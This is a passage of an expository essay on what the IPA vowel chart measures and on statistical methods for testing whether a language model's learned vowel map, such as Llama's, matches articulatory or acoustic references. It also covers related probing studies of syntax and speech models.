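| **Jaw higher** | [i], "beat" | [ɪ], "bit" |
| **Jaw lower** | [e], "bait" | [ɛ], "bet" |

The jaw drops from "beat" to "bait" while the tongue keeps its shape. From "beat" to "bit", the jaw hardly moves, but the tongue sinks by about three millimetres relative to the jaw. Both changes lower the top of the tongue, so whether it is higher for "bit" or "bait" depends on which movement is larger in a given speaker. On this account, the tongue moves systematically, and the vowels appear out of order because tongue height combines two movements in one measurement. The pattern is only a tendency, however. All six speakers in Ladefoged's X-ray films had the difference in jaw opening, but only three had a clear difference in how far they raised the tongue.

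Fischer-Jørgensen argued that height means the distance between the tongue and the palate relative to other vowels in the same series. The vowels in a series are all front or all back, all rounded or all unrounded, and all tense or all lax. Jones had put the unrounded vowel [ɑ] in the same column as the rounded vowels [ɔ], [o] and [u], because in many languages it is the only low back vowel. Since [ɔ] and [ɑ] belong to different series, it doesn't matter under Fischer-Jørgensen's definition which of them has the higher tongue.

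This defence removes most of the contradictions, but it turns the chart into a set of separate scales, so a horizontal line across it no longer means "same height". It therefore can't justify comparing the vowels of "bit", "bait" and "bot" on a single scale of tongue height.

Fischer-Jørgensen also thought that critics such as Wood were really attacking Daniel Jones, because the founders of phonetics had written about how open a vowel was, or how far the tongue was from the palate, and Jones had made the single highest point of the tongue the standard. Wood replied that Meyer published the awkward results seven years before Jones introduced the cardinal vowels, and that phoneticians were already using the highest part of the tongue as a reference in the 1880s. Wood has the stronger case on the dates, but relative height could still be a good description regardless of who introduced that reference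 point.

The second argument in the defence comes from *phonology*, the study of how languages organize their sounds. In Finnish and Turkish, the vowels within a word have to agree in being front or back, a pattern known as vowel harmony. Turkish has a separate rule for rounding. To the ear, fronting and rounding blend into a single scale from dark to bright, with [u] at the dark end and [i] at the bright end. The front rounded vowel [y] falls in the middle, and so does [ɯ], which is [u] without the rounding. Even trained phoneticians find these two hard to tell apart. Yet many phonological rules change the position of the tongue without changing the lips, or the reverse. If the rules depended only on sound, one would expect them to treat [y] and [ɯ] alike.

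Vowel length supports the same conclusion. In many languages, the lower the vowel, the longer it lasts, so [a] is longer than [ɛ], [ɛ] than [e], and [e] than [i]. It's hard to see why the sound of low vowels would require this, but the jaw has to move further for them, which takes more time.

Fischer-Jørgensen even questioned whether people hear height at all. She asked Danish listeners with no phonetic training to group vowels by how similar they sounded. The listeners often separated front vowels from back ones but never high vowels from low ones, even when she gave them only [i], [y] and [u] along with three much lower vowels. Most of them told her that [u] did not belong with [i] and [y]. She acknowledged that later researchers, using finer methods, found a dimension of height in listeners' judgments. Her result therefore shows only that these listeners found height hard to hear as a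 separate quality.

Catford gave good reason to believe that the chart's two axes began as descriptions of the tongue, even if Jones later spaced the vowels along them by sound. Henry Sweet, who developed Bell's system, advised students to whisper vowels so that they could feel their muscles better, and criticized German phoneticians for classifying vowels by ear. If Bell and Sweet had actually been working by ear, they would have put [y] and [ɯ] between [i] and [u], but they made rounding a separate dimension.

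Fischer-Jørgensen concluded that vowel height is both articulatory and auditory, and granted that its connection with sound is probably simpler than its connection with articulation. For the horizontal dimension, she wanted to keep frontness and rounding as movements and add brightness as a quality of sound. She also conceded that the classical system ignores the throat.

### A third option: where the passage is narrowest

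Wood started with the throat. The formants depend heavily on where the passage from the vocal folds to the lips is narrowest and how narrow it is there. In "beat" the passage is narrowest under the hard palate, so the narrowing is close to the highest point of the tongue. In "bot" it is narrowest deep in the throat, where the root of the tongue approaches the back wall, so the highest point of the tongue is several centimetres from the place that most affects the formants.

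Wood illustrated this with two American speakers whose vowel in "but" had baffled an earlier researcher. One speaker had the top of the tongue in the same position for "but" as for "bat". The other had it higher and further back than for "bot". In terms of the chart, the two seemed to be making entirely different vowels. Wood estimated the width of the whole passage from the X-rays and found that they were doing nearly the same thing. In both speakers, all three vowels had their narrowest point about five centimetres above the vocal folds, and the vowels differed in the size of the opening there:

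| Vowel | Cross-section at the narrowest point |
|---|---|
| "bot" | 0.5 to 1.0 cm² |
| "but" | 1.5 to 2.0 cm² |
| "bat" | 2.5 to 3.0 cm² |

The back vowels whose tongue heights had looked random also followed a pattern. In every set, speakers narrowed the throat slightly higher up for vowels like [o] and [ɔ] than for vowels like [ɑ] and [a].

Wood proposed four places of constriction: the hard palate, the soft palate, the upper throat and the lower throat. The jaw, the lips and the degree of narrowing distinguish vowels that share a place. Three of the four places correspond to the movements that scholars had recognized before Bell. The scheme is articulatory, but it groups vowels differently from the chart. The chart classes the vowels of "bat" and "beat" together as front vowels, whereas Wood groups the vowel of "bat" with that of "bot". Wood's scheme has no central vowels, because he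 found no tracing in which the tongue narrowed the passage halfway between front and back.

Fischer-Jørgensen objected that phoneticians can't agree on the number of places of constriction. Björn Lindblom and Johan Sundberg had counted three, and Catford tentatively six. The narrowest point for a vowel like [o] can also vary from person to person as much as the highest point of the tongue does. Her main complaint was that Wood's scheme makes phonological rules clumsy. Danish distinguishes four heights among its front vowels, where Wood allowed for two, and vowel harmony is easier to state with one category "back" than with three places. Wood answered that combining place with jaw opening still gives Danish its four categories, and that vowel harmony in Mongolian turned out to depend on the width of the throat. Each side could cite languages that supported it, so phonology doesn't settle the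 dispute.

The old chart survived all this partly because many of its users never needed it to be anatomically accurate. Wood observed that a system for sorting vowels keeps working as long as its categories stay distinct, even if the explanation behind them is wrong. A teacher can use "high front vowel" as a name for the vowel in "beat" without caring where the tongue is. A century of successful use is therefore weak evidence about which reading is correct.

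### Newer measurements

Researchers can now record the tongue and the voice together without X-rays. Three recent studies did so and seem to contradict one another.

Noiray, Iskarous and Whalen (2014), in *Variability in English vowels is comparable in articulation and acoustics*, used ultrasound to film the tongues of seven American speakers, who said "heed", "hid", "aid", "head" and "had" 15 times each. They wanted to know whether neighbouring vowels are easier to tell apart by sound than by tongue height. Tongue height is in millimetres and sound in hertz, so for each pair of vowels they computed

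d = (mean of vowel 1 − mean of vowel 2) / s

where s is the typical spread of the repetitions around their mean. The result has no unit, and a larger d, whatever its sign, means a cleaner separation. For the sound they used F1 minus the pitch of the voice, a common acoustic stand-in for height. In 28 comparisons (four pairs for each of seven speakers), the sound separated the vowels better 13 times, the tongue did so 10 times, and the two were about equal 5 times.

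On average, d was 0.62 larger for the sound, with a standard error of 0.82. The difference isn't significant, but the estimate is so uncertain that the sound could still have a considerable advantage. Seven speakers are too few to show that the two are "comparable".

Noiray and colleagues also looked at the old reversal, in which the tongue is lower for "hid" than for "aid". Critics had used it to argue that the chart describes sound, assuming that the vowels stay in order acoustically even when the tongue positions do not. Three of the seven speakers showed the reversal, and in all three F1 was reversed as well. Noiray and colleagues concluded that the sound faithfully reflects the tongue.

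The paper's table of averages makes this less convincing. Two other speakers, whose tongues kept to the expected order, also had a higher F1 for "hid" than for "aid", so F1 was reversed in five of the seven speakers. Three speakers picked at random from the seven would have a 29% chance of all being among those five, so the agreement is weak evidence that the sound follows the tongue. The table also counts against a simple acoustic reading, because F1 doesn't put the two vowels in the chart's order for most of these speakers. Listeners can still tell the words apart, probably because the vowel in "aid" lasts about 1.4 times as long and the formants move differently during the two vowels.

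Strycharczuk and colleagues recorded 40 speakers from the north of England saying "bid", "bed", "bad", "bod" and "bud". They compared 16 ways of measuring the tongue in ultrasound images, such as the location of its highest point, the height of a particular spot on its surface, and its curvature. They then trained a classifier on 30 speakers to recognize the five vowels from pairs of these measures, and tested it on the other 10. It was right 61% of the time on average, 70% with the best pair, and 95% when it used formants instead.

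No single tongue measure was best for every vowel. Jones defined backness by how far forward the tongue's highest point lies, and this measure was among the worst at distinguishing vowels. Strycharczuk and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the gap between 61% and 95%, because the tongue measurements may contain more error and because the lips affect the formants but don't appear in the images.

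The researchers found a correlation of 0.94 between the front-to-back position of the middle of the tongue and F2. For height, the best measure reached only −0.71 with F1, and the height of the tongue's highest point reached −0.60. In these vowels, then, describing the tongue and describing the sound are nearly equivalent for backness, but less so for height. All five vowels are lax, though, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with tense vowels, the correlation between height and F1 was stronger and the one between front-to-back position and F2 was somewhat weaker.

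Moran, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Interindividual vocal tract diversity influences the phonetic diversification of spoken languages*, used MRI films of 32 speakers of American English saying "beat", "bait", "pot", "boat" and "boot". They marked 95 points along the outline of the mouth and throat in each image and measured the formants at the same moments. For both the outlines and the formants, they divided the variation within each vowel by the variation between vowels. A ratio of zero would mean that all speakers produced a given vowel identically. The ratio was 0.548 for the shape of the vocal tract and 0.065 for the formants. Relative to the differences between vowels, speakers therefore differed about eight times as much in shape as in sound.

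Palate shape explains some of the variation between speakers. People with short, rounded palates also rounded the tongue more, which helped them produce similar sounds. They didn't compensate completely, so palate shape still affected the formants. Despite the variation, the average vocal tract shapes for the five vowels formed a pattern much like the usual plot of F1 against F2.

### How the studies can all be right

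Imagine two speakers who repeat their vowels with perfect consistency. One has a steep palate and the other a flat one, so they need different tongue positions to make the same sounds. For any given vowel, tongue position differs only between the speakers, and the sound does not vary at all.

Noiray and colleagues measured variation within each speaker. Moran and colleagues compared speakers after averaging each one's repetitions, which removed most of that variation. The classifier of Strycharczuk and colleagues also had to generalize from some speakers to others, although they first rescaled each person's measurements to reduce the effect of anatomy.

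The results also depend on what the researchers measured. The 95 points in the MRI study include the hard palate and the front of the spine, which differ between people and which nobody can move to speak. Moran and colleagues removed the effects of sex and overall size but deliberately kept differences in shape, so part of the 0.548 may be due to anatomy rather than articulation. Noiray and colleagues represented the whole tongue by its highest point, but a speaker could vary the lips or the throat considerably without moving that point. Even two points on the upper surface of the same tongue can give different results. Strycharczuk and colleagues found that "bad" and "bud" are about equally high at the front point but clearly differ in height at the back one.

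The studies also differ in their choice of vowels. The ultrasound study of American speakers used five words whose front vowels form a series, each close to the next, while the MRI study used five vowels from across the chart. A measure that easily separates "beat" from "boot" may still separate "hid" from "aid" poorly.

The measurements suggest that each speaker's tongue positions are fairly regular, but that speakers resemble each other more in their sounds than in those positions. A chart that is supposed to hold for all speakers is therefore more plausibly a description of sound. The acoustic reading doesn't hold in every detail, since the chart's order of "hid" and "aid" doesn't match F1 either. The articulatory reading still plausibly accounts for backness, rounding and the way many languages pattern their vowels.

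### What a match or a mismatch can mean

The readings agree at a coarse level. Front vowels differ from back ones in both tongue position and F2, and the MRI study found similar layouts for vocal tract shapes and formants. A model that reproduces this layout might reflect regularities in sound, movement or the way languages group their vowels. The match would be evidence that the model's arrangement has something in common with human vowels, but it would not show what they share.

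A closer match to the chart does not help validate the finding, because the chart's finer details are its least reliable. For example, a model that places the vowel in "bit" above the one in "bait" agrees with the chart, but not with tongue height in any of Wood's seven sets or with F1 in five of the seven speakers Noiray and colleagues recorded. A model that reverses the two vowels disagrees with the chart but matches what many speakers do.

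So the differences between Llama's map and the vowel chart are not yet evidence that the map differs from human anatomy. To show that, someone would have to compare the map with measurements of tongues or vocal tracts, and say which measure they were using.

A model can depart from the vowel chart and still match human hearing, and even a plot of F1 against F2 would not be enough to capture how people hear vowels. Vaissière describes experiments in which listeners adjusted a single peak until, together with F1, it matched a complete vowel. For [i], they set the peak well above F2, close to the third or fourth formant, which suggests that the ear combines the higher formants instead of picking out the second. When Fischer-Jørgensen's Danish listeners sorted vowels by similarity, they relied on brightness and ignored height. A model that arranged its vowels only from dark to bright would match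 the chart poorly but resemble those listeners.

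## Deciding what kind of match the reference allows

After settling what the chart describes, a researcher still has to decide how much of it a model should reproduce. The model's vowels could fall into the chart's groups, follow its order from high to low, or keep the same distances from one another. Matching the distances would be the most impressive result, but only if distances on the chart mean something. A metro map with evenly spaced stations, for example, shows the order of the stations but not how far apart they are.

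### Scales and the changes they survive

Measurement theory deals with this problem. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, mainly about what "measurement" means. The committee had used a loudness scale by the American psychologist Stevens as its test case. In one of the field's best-known papers, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement.

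| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that leave this intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | which things belong together | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | order | any function that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and the relative size of differences | y = ax + b, with a above zero | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | all of this, and ratios | y = ax, with a above zero | length in metres |

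An *admissible transformation* is a change of scale that preserves all the information in a measurement, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a numerical statement as *meaningful* if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true.

For example, the ratio of two temperatures depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the temperature was 100 °F yesterday and is 110 °F today, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so it is not meaningful to say that today is "10% hotter". Ratios of temperature differences are the same in both units. If three days have temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

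Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement. In 1971, David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out the stricter *representational theory of measurement*. It requires the numbers to mirror relations that people can observe among the things being measured, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. For example, people can lay two rigid rods side by side to see which is longer, and laying them end to end corresponds to adding their lengths.

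In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe a scale that falls short of this standard. In 1860 Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation out of just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can detect. He treated these as equal steps without evidence that they were. Anyone who wants to measure distances on the vowel chart has to give better grounds for treating its steps as equal than Fechner did.

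### Are the steps of vowel height equal?

Daniel Jones thought the cardinal vowels were equally spaced. Ashby (2016), in *Experimental phonetics in Britain, 1890–1940*, quotes him comparing them to the degrees of a temperature scale, which would make vowel height an interval scale. According to *Daniel Jones, Paul Passy, and the development of the cardinal vowel system*, Jones first claimed that the tongue moved in equal steps, but had to fall back on a mixture of articulatory and auditory criteria. His textbook, as quoted by English Speech Services, describes the "acoustic separation" between neighbouring vowels as equal, or nearly so, but Ladefoged complained that Jones never defined this separation.

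Ashby found a partial definition in Jones's work on Russian. When Jones placed one vowel midway between two others, he meant halfway in semitones between the pitches of the whispered vowels. Each semitone multiplies the frequency by about 1.06 rather than adding a fixed amount. But the pitch of a whispered vowel roughly corresponds to F2, and the vowels in question were all high, so the definition helps with backness and rounding but not height.

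Jones's 1917 recordings of the cardinal vowels can't be used for this test because the equipment lost the lowest frequencies. As a result, Ashby measured an F1 of nearly 500 hertz for [i], where 300 or less would be normal. Students still learned the vowels from these recordings for a generation, so they must have relied on more than the first two formants.

English vowels show why the choice of scale matters. *Nominal male vowel speech sounds and first three formant frequencies* (Cook, 1999) reproduces values for men that Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney published in 1952. F1 is 270 hertz for "beat", 390 for "bit", 530 for "bet" and 660 for "bat". The table below gives the steps between them in hertz, semitones and mels. The mel scale is based on listeners' judgments of pitch and is commonly computed as 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz.

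| Step | Hertz | Semitones | Mels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beat" to "bit" | 120 | 6.4 | 131 |
| "bit" to "bet" | 140 | 5.3 | 136 |
| "bet" to "bat" | 130 | 3.8 | 113 |

The steps are nearly equal in hertz, but in semitones the first is 1.7 times as large as the last. Converting to mels changes the relative step sizes less, because the mel scale is close to linear at low frequencies. Even so, the step from "beat" to "bit" is smaller than the step from "bet" to "bat" in hertz but larger in semitones and mels. The order of the four vowels is the same in all three columns.

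Frequency is on a ratio scale and nobody disputes the hertz values, but it is an open question whether equal steps of F1 are equal steps of vowel height. The physicist Ernst Mach noticed a similar difficulty with thermometers. Different liquids expand unevenly relative to one another, so two rises in temperature can be equal on one thermometer and unequal on another. Mach concluded that people have to choose a standard liquid by convention.

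Phoneticians are a little better off, because they can ask listeners which of two gaps between vowels sounds larger. With few vowels, these comparisons may still not determine the spacing precisely. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three items at 1, 1.5 and 3. If we know only that the second gap is larger than the first, the third item could be anywhere above 2. With 20 or more reasonably spaced items, such comparisons come close to fixing an interval scale, but Jones's front series has only four vowels.

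Agreement among experts doesn't make the steps equal either. *Vowels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Southern California, cites 14 out of 15 judgments of Gaelic vowels as evidence that trained phoneticians can use the cardinal vowels reliably. But phoneticians could agree even if the steps were unequal, just as people can agree on the reading of a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks.

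The safest choice is to treat height as ordinal, and only within a series such as the front unrounded vowels. Even within a series, the order doesn't hold for pairs like the vowels of "bit" and "bait", whose order varies between speakers. The chart's symbols record rounding as a nominal variable.

Distances that combine height and backness are a bigger problem, because the chart has no common unit for the two. Formants do not automatically supply one, because which vowels are closer can depend on the scale. In Peterson and Barney's data, the vowel in "bet" is closer to "beat" than to "father" if F1 and F2 are in hertz (520 against 776), but closer to "father" if they are in semitones (10.6 against 12.3). *Formant frequencies of vowels in 13 accents of the British Isles* uses the Bark scale, another auditory scale, and then standardizes the values, shifting and stretching them to a standard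 spread. That is sensible for a plot, but it makes the plot's proportions partly the phonetician's choice.

### What survives when a plot is stretched

Luce and Suppes trace the idea of admissible transformations to geometry. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein characterized a geometry by the properties that stay the same under a given set of transformations. Lengths and angles, for instance, stay the same when someone shifts, rotates or reflects a drawing.

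A researcher who lays a model's plot over a vowel chart usually has to stretch or tilt it as well. An *affine map* covers all of these changes, and its formula is

y = Ax + b

Here x is a vowel's position on one plot and y is its position on the other, A is a square table of numbers, and b is a shift. In two dimensions, this amounts to

y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + b₁

y₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂ + b₂

On a single axis it reduces to y = ax + b, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

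Affine maps preserve straight lines, as long as A doesn't flatten the whole plot. Any point on the line through two vowels p and q can be written as p + t(q − p). The map sends it to p′ + t(q′ − p′), where p′ and q′ are the new positions of the two vowels. The point is still on the line through them, and because t hasn't changed, a vowel halfway between them (t = ½) stays halfway.

Stretching a chart in one direction can change its angles and the order of its distances. If "boot" is one unit to the right of "beat" and "bat" is two units below "beat", stretching the chart sideways by a factor of three puts "boot" three units from "beat", so "bat" is now the nearer neighbour.

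The model's numbers have admissible transformations too. Rotating all of Llama's embeddings in their 2,048-dimensional space, and adjusting every layer's weights to compensate, would leave the outputs unchanged. Uneven stretching would be harder to compensate for, because Llama rescales the running list by its overall size before each layer uses it, and stretching changes that size, unlike rotation. This gives some basis for comparing distances inside Llama. The chart has less structure than the model, so it limits the match to the structure they share.

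Affine maps are also very flexible. In two dimensions they have six free numbers, four in A and two in b. Three vowels give six equations, two per vowel, which is enough to solve for all six numbers. An affine map can therefore carry any three vowels to any three positions without error, provided neither set lies on a straight line. A researcher could place a model's "beat", "boot" and "bot" exactly on the chart even after mixing up the labels.

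A good fit is harder to get by chance with more vowels, but it is still easy to be too impressed by one. If the labels of n vowels are shuffled at random, the best affine map still accounts, on average, for 2/(n − 1) of their spread on the chart, which is half for five vowels and 22% for ten.

The danger grows if the researcher can use all of the model's dimensions. With k axes, the average becomes k/(n − 1), up to a maximum of 1. An embedding has 2,048 numbers and English has at most a couple of dozen vowels, so some projection of the embeddings will almost always reproduce the vowel chart exactly, and another will reproduce the chart with its labels shuffled.

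### How much adjusting went into Llama's map

McLaughlin and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing their axes with PCA, which makes no use of the chart. But they still had to decide which components to plot. For consonants they plotted the second and third, because those contained the "least noisy" phonetic information. Having several planes to choose from makes it more likely that one will show a pattern by chance, just as inspecting several axes does. This is less of a worry for the vowels, which they plotted on the first two components, the usual choice.

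The head's outputs clustered around the phoneme vectors only after more adjustment. Because the outputs were much smaller than the vectors, McLaughlin and colleagues multiplied the outputs' values on each component by 25. They also added 8 to each value, without saying why they chose that number.

This affine map applies the same scaling and shift, y = 25x + 8, to both axes. It can't bend, tilt or unevenly stretch the pattern, so it can't have created a similarity in shape. But the overlap is only weak evidence, because the map can move one pattern on top of another. The relevant evidence is that the clusters had the same relative arrangement as the vectors, which McLaughlin and colleagues judged by eye.

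The shift also matters for the description of front vowels as positive and back vowels as negative, because zero on the combined plot corresponds to −0.32 in the head's original outputs. Front vowels have higher values than back vowels both before and after the adjustment, but their values may not be positive in both cases.

McLaughlin and colleagues rely most on the finding that some vowels lie along straight lines. This is a good choice in one respect, because any affine map keeps straight lines straight. But ten vowels form 120 groups of three, and some of those groups will be nearly straight by chance. The researchers did not measure how straight the lines were or compare them with lines in shuffled data. They also drew their "Llama" version of the IPA chart to preserve these lines, so its agreement with the plot isn't a separate result.

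### A probe's weights are not the vowel's position

Another difficulty is that the points on Llama's map show the weights of a probe, and the weights that best detect a property may not match the direction in which the model encodes it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014 for recordings of brain activity, and the same mathematics applies to language models.

Suppose a model has just two internal numbers. The first is s + n, where s indicates whether a word contains a certain vowel and n is something irrelevant, such as how common the word is. The second is n alone. The best way to recover s is to subtract the second number from the first, so a good probe has the weights (1, −1). But changing the vowel changes only the first number, so the model encodes the vowel in the direction (1, 0). The probe gives the second number a large weight, even though that number contains no information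 about the vowel, because subtracting it removes n.

If n is three times as strong in the first number, the best weights are (1, −3), about 72 degrees away from the encoding direction. Two vowels could therefore be far apart on a map of probe weights because the probe had to cancel different noise for each. The overall size of the weights can also mislead, because it depends partly on how the researcher trained the probe, and a vowel with small weights will appear near the centre of the plot whatever their direction.

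Haufe and colleagues also gave a correction. For a single property, multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations (a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together) gives the encoding direction, up to a scale factor:

a ∝ Σw

In the example, if s and n vary equally and independently, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). A probe for 44 phonemes at once needs a further correction for phonemes that tend to occur in the same words. For one phoneme, a simpler way to get the same direction is to subtract the average activation for words that don't contain it from the average for words that do.

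This doesn't undermine the rhyming intervention. A useful probe's weights always point at least partly in the encoding direction, so adding them to an embedding moves it partly in that direction.

The damage to the map is probably limited too. The clusters of head outputs come from Llama's activations, so they don't depend on the probe's weights. McLaughlin and colleagues report that these clusters have the same relative arrangement as the phoneme vectors. A better map would plot the average head output for each vowel. The researcher could then measure how closely the phoneme vectors match those averages.

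### Choosing a statistic that fits the claim

Stevens recommended using only statistics that survive a scale's admissible transformations, though he admitted that breaking this rule often leads to useful results. For a claim about order, the natural choice is a *rank correlation*, which replaces each value with its position in the order. If d is the difference between a vowel's two positions, the usual formula is

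ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σ here means the sum over all n vowels. Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders score −1. Stevens objected that the formula treats successive ranks as equally spaced, and so listed it under interval scales. But stretching the original scale doesn't change the ranks, so the formula passes his own test for ordinal data.

With few vowels, one misplaced vowel can decide the result. Suppose a model has the front vowels /i/, /ɛ/, /æ/ and /a/ in the chart's order, except that /a/ is at the high end instead of the low end, as on Llama's map. The rank correlation is −0.2, but it rises to 1 if /a/ is excluded. A researcher who thinks /a/ has unreliable labels should therefore exclude it before looking at the plot.

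A *permutation test* estimates the probability of getting a match this good by chance. The researcher shuffles the vowel labels, repeats the whole analysis, including any choice of components, and records the score. After thousands of shuffles, the estimate is the share that scored at least as well as the real labels. Five vowels have only 120 possible orders, so the probability cannot be below 1 in 120.

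The way labels are shuffled has to suit the claim. A model that separated front from back vowels and ignored height would still match the reference labels clearly better than completely shuffled ones. To test height, the researcher should shuffle labels only within the front, central and back groups. With four front, two central and four back vowels, there are 1,152 such arrangements.

For a claim about shape, a researcher can use a *Procrustes fit*, which shifts, rotates, reflects and uniformly resizes one plot to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining error. Unlike a general affine map, it can't stretch the two axes by different amounts, so it preserves angles and the order of distances. It still needs a permutation test, because some random shuffles of the vowels will also fit fairly well.

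Researchers can also compare the model with the reference without drawing a plot, by calculating the distance between every pair of vowels in each and correlating the two sets of distances. This works without selecting components, even if one side has 2,048 dimensions and the other has two. Ten vowels give 45 distances, but each vowel appears in nine of them, so the usual significance test for 45 independent values would overstate the significance. Shuffling the vowels and recalculating the correlation avoids this problem.

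| Claim about the model's vowels | Scale that it presupposes | Suitable statistic | Does the IPA chart support the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They form the same groups | nominal | share of vowels grouped correctly, with a permutation test | yes |
| They have the same order of height | ordinal | rank correlation, shuffling within groups | within a series, apart from disputed pairs |
| Their steps of height have the same relative sizes | interval | ordinary correlation | doubtful, since no one has shown that the steps are equal |
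| They lie on the same straight lines, with the same proportions along them | interval on each axis | affine fit with a permutation test | doubtful, for the same reason |
| They form the same shape | interval, with a common unit for both axes | Procrustes fit with a permutation test | no; use formants on a stated scale |
| The same pairs are close together or far apart | at least an order of distances | rank correlation of distance matrices, shuffling vowels | no; use formants on a stated scale or listeners' similarity judgments |

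## Scoring the model against more than one reference

Even a well-chosen statistic measures only how closely a model matches one reference. Suppose the heights of a model's vowels correlate at 0.7 with their heights on the IPA chart. That would be good evidence for the chart's pattern if every other plausible ordering reached 0.2, but poor evidence if a table of English spellings reached 0.8. Researchers looking for grammar in language models faced this problem years before the Llama study. In 2020, two groups tested how much the choice of reference matters by changing the reference while keeping the model and the sentences the same.

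### Two ways to draw the same sentence

A *dependency tree* links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. Linguists disagree about where to put function words such as "has" and "from". In a sentence with the phrases "has chased" and "from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used annotation scheme, puts "chased" at the top of the tree, with "room" depending on "chased" and "from" depending on "room". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), puts "has" at the top, and "room" depends on "from", which depends on "chased".

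Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared the two schemes in 13 languages, using the early language models BERT and ELMo. Their probe looks for a matrix B that turns distances inside the model into distances in the tree. For the activations h₁ and h₂ of two words, it tries to make

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ number of links between the two words

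A second probe estimates how far each word is from the top of the tree. Together the two probes yield a complete tree, and the score is the share of words attached to the correct head.

UD scored higher than SUD in most languages. In BERT, UD led by an average of 3 percentage points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe could use all layers, and by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. SUD scored higher in Basque, and there was no clear difference in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

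Across languages, UD's lead had a correlation of 0.82 with the extra height of the SUD trees, where height is the longest path from the top of a tree to the bottom. Function words add links to SUD trees, so their average height is 5.9, compared with 4.2 for UD. SUD nearly doubles the height in Japanese but adds less than one link in Basque.

Tall trees may simply be harder to recover. Kulmizev and colleagues checked this by training full parsers, programs whose only job is to draw such trees. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD, an insignificant difference, so SUD isn't harder for every method. But a parser can use the model's information in any way that works, while the probe has to turn tree distances into geometric ones, which may be harder when the tree is tall. UD's lead could therefore come from its fit with the probe as well as its fit with BERT.

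### The same roles in different layers

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) found that the choice of reference can also change where a property seems to be located in a model. They studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is "Arg0" in the PropBank scheme, an "Agent" in VerbNet and a "Buyer" in FrameNet. PropBank stays close to syntax, FrameNet describes situations in detail, and VerbNet is in between.

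The same English sentences carried labels from all three schemes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a probe for each scheme on a multilingual version of BERT and let it learn how much weight to give each layer. The probes were about equally accurate, at 92% to 96%. But the PropBank probe relied on the layers most useful for syntax to represent the verb, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers with information about word identity. A researcher who had used only PropBank would have concluded that BERT handles this part of the task together with syntax.

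Labels from the same scheme can also differ between corpora. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. The German PropBank labels came from a corpus originally annotated with FrameNet, and their numbering was consistent only within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suspect that this led the probe to learn groups of verbs with similar meanings.

It is hard to tell how many researchers have followed these examples. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models. It records 32 facts about each study, including its models, languages and methods, but not its annotation scheme, though it does call for "more explicit theoretical commitments". It found that 81% of the studies were purely observational, and that 85% of the 147 that used probes reported recovering syntactic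 information. When success is this common, one more success with a single scheme is little evidence that the scheme is the best description of the model.

### Speech models and the two readings of the chart

For vowels, the obvious rivals are the articulatory and acoustic readings. Researchers have tested both on speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, asked whether such models represent the features of speech sounds as directions. The sounds [b] and [d] are voiced, and [p] and [t] are their voiceless counterparts. If voicing is a direction, adding the difference between [d] and [t] to [p] should give roughly [b]:

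[b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t])

The researchers took their features from PanPhon, a database that describes each IPA symbol by properties such as voiced, nasal, high and back. They could test 16 features with 236 sets of four English sounds from TIMIT, and three more only with recordings from 95 other languages. An equation counted as correct if its result was more similar to the target sound than a random other sound was, but less similar than another recording of the target was. HuBERT, the best of the three models, was correct on 94% of the sets, and the other two were correct on 92% and 61%. On the recordings from other languages, the best score was 93%, although the models were trained only on English.

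The comparison with plain sound depends on how the recordings are cut. Choi and colleagues ran the same test on a standard summary of the sound spectrum, which involves no learning, and it passed on only 19% of the English sets. When they cut the recordings into single sounds before computing the summary, it passed on 67%, more than the weakest speech model did. Some of the arithmetic is therefore already present in the sound. The test is also fairly lenient, because [p] and [d] resemble [b] more than most sounds do.

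Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They computed a vector for each feature by subtracting the average of the sounds without it from the average of the sounds with it. They then added multiples of this vector to a model's representation of a recorded sound, turned the result back into audio and measured it. Adding more of the "high" vector lowered F1, more of "low" raised it, and more of "back" or "round" lowered F2. The formants moved gradually with the size of the vector, as phonetic theory predicts. Vectors from the plain sound summary gave almost no such control over the formants.

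This result seems to support the acoustic reading, but earlier work had found similar support for the articulatory one. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) reports that Cheol Jun Cho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between features from speech models and measured movements of the vocal tract. They measured the movements with electromagnetic articulography, which tracks small sensors on the tongue and lips.

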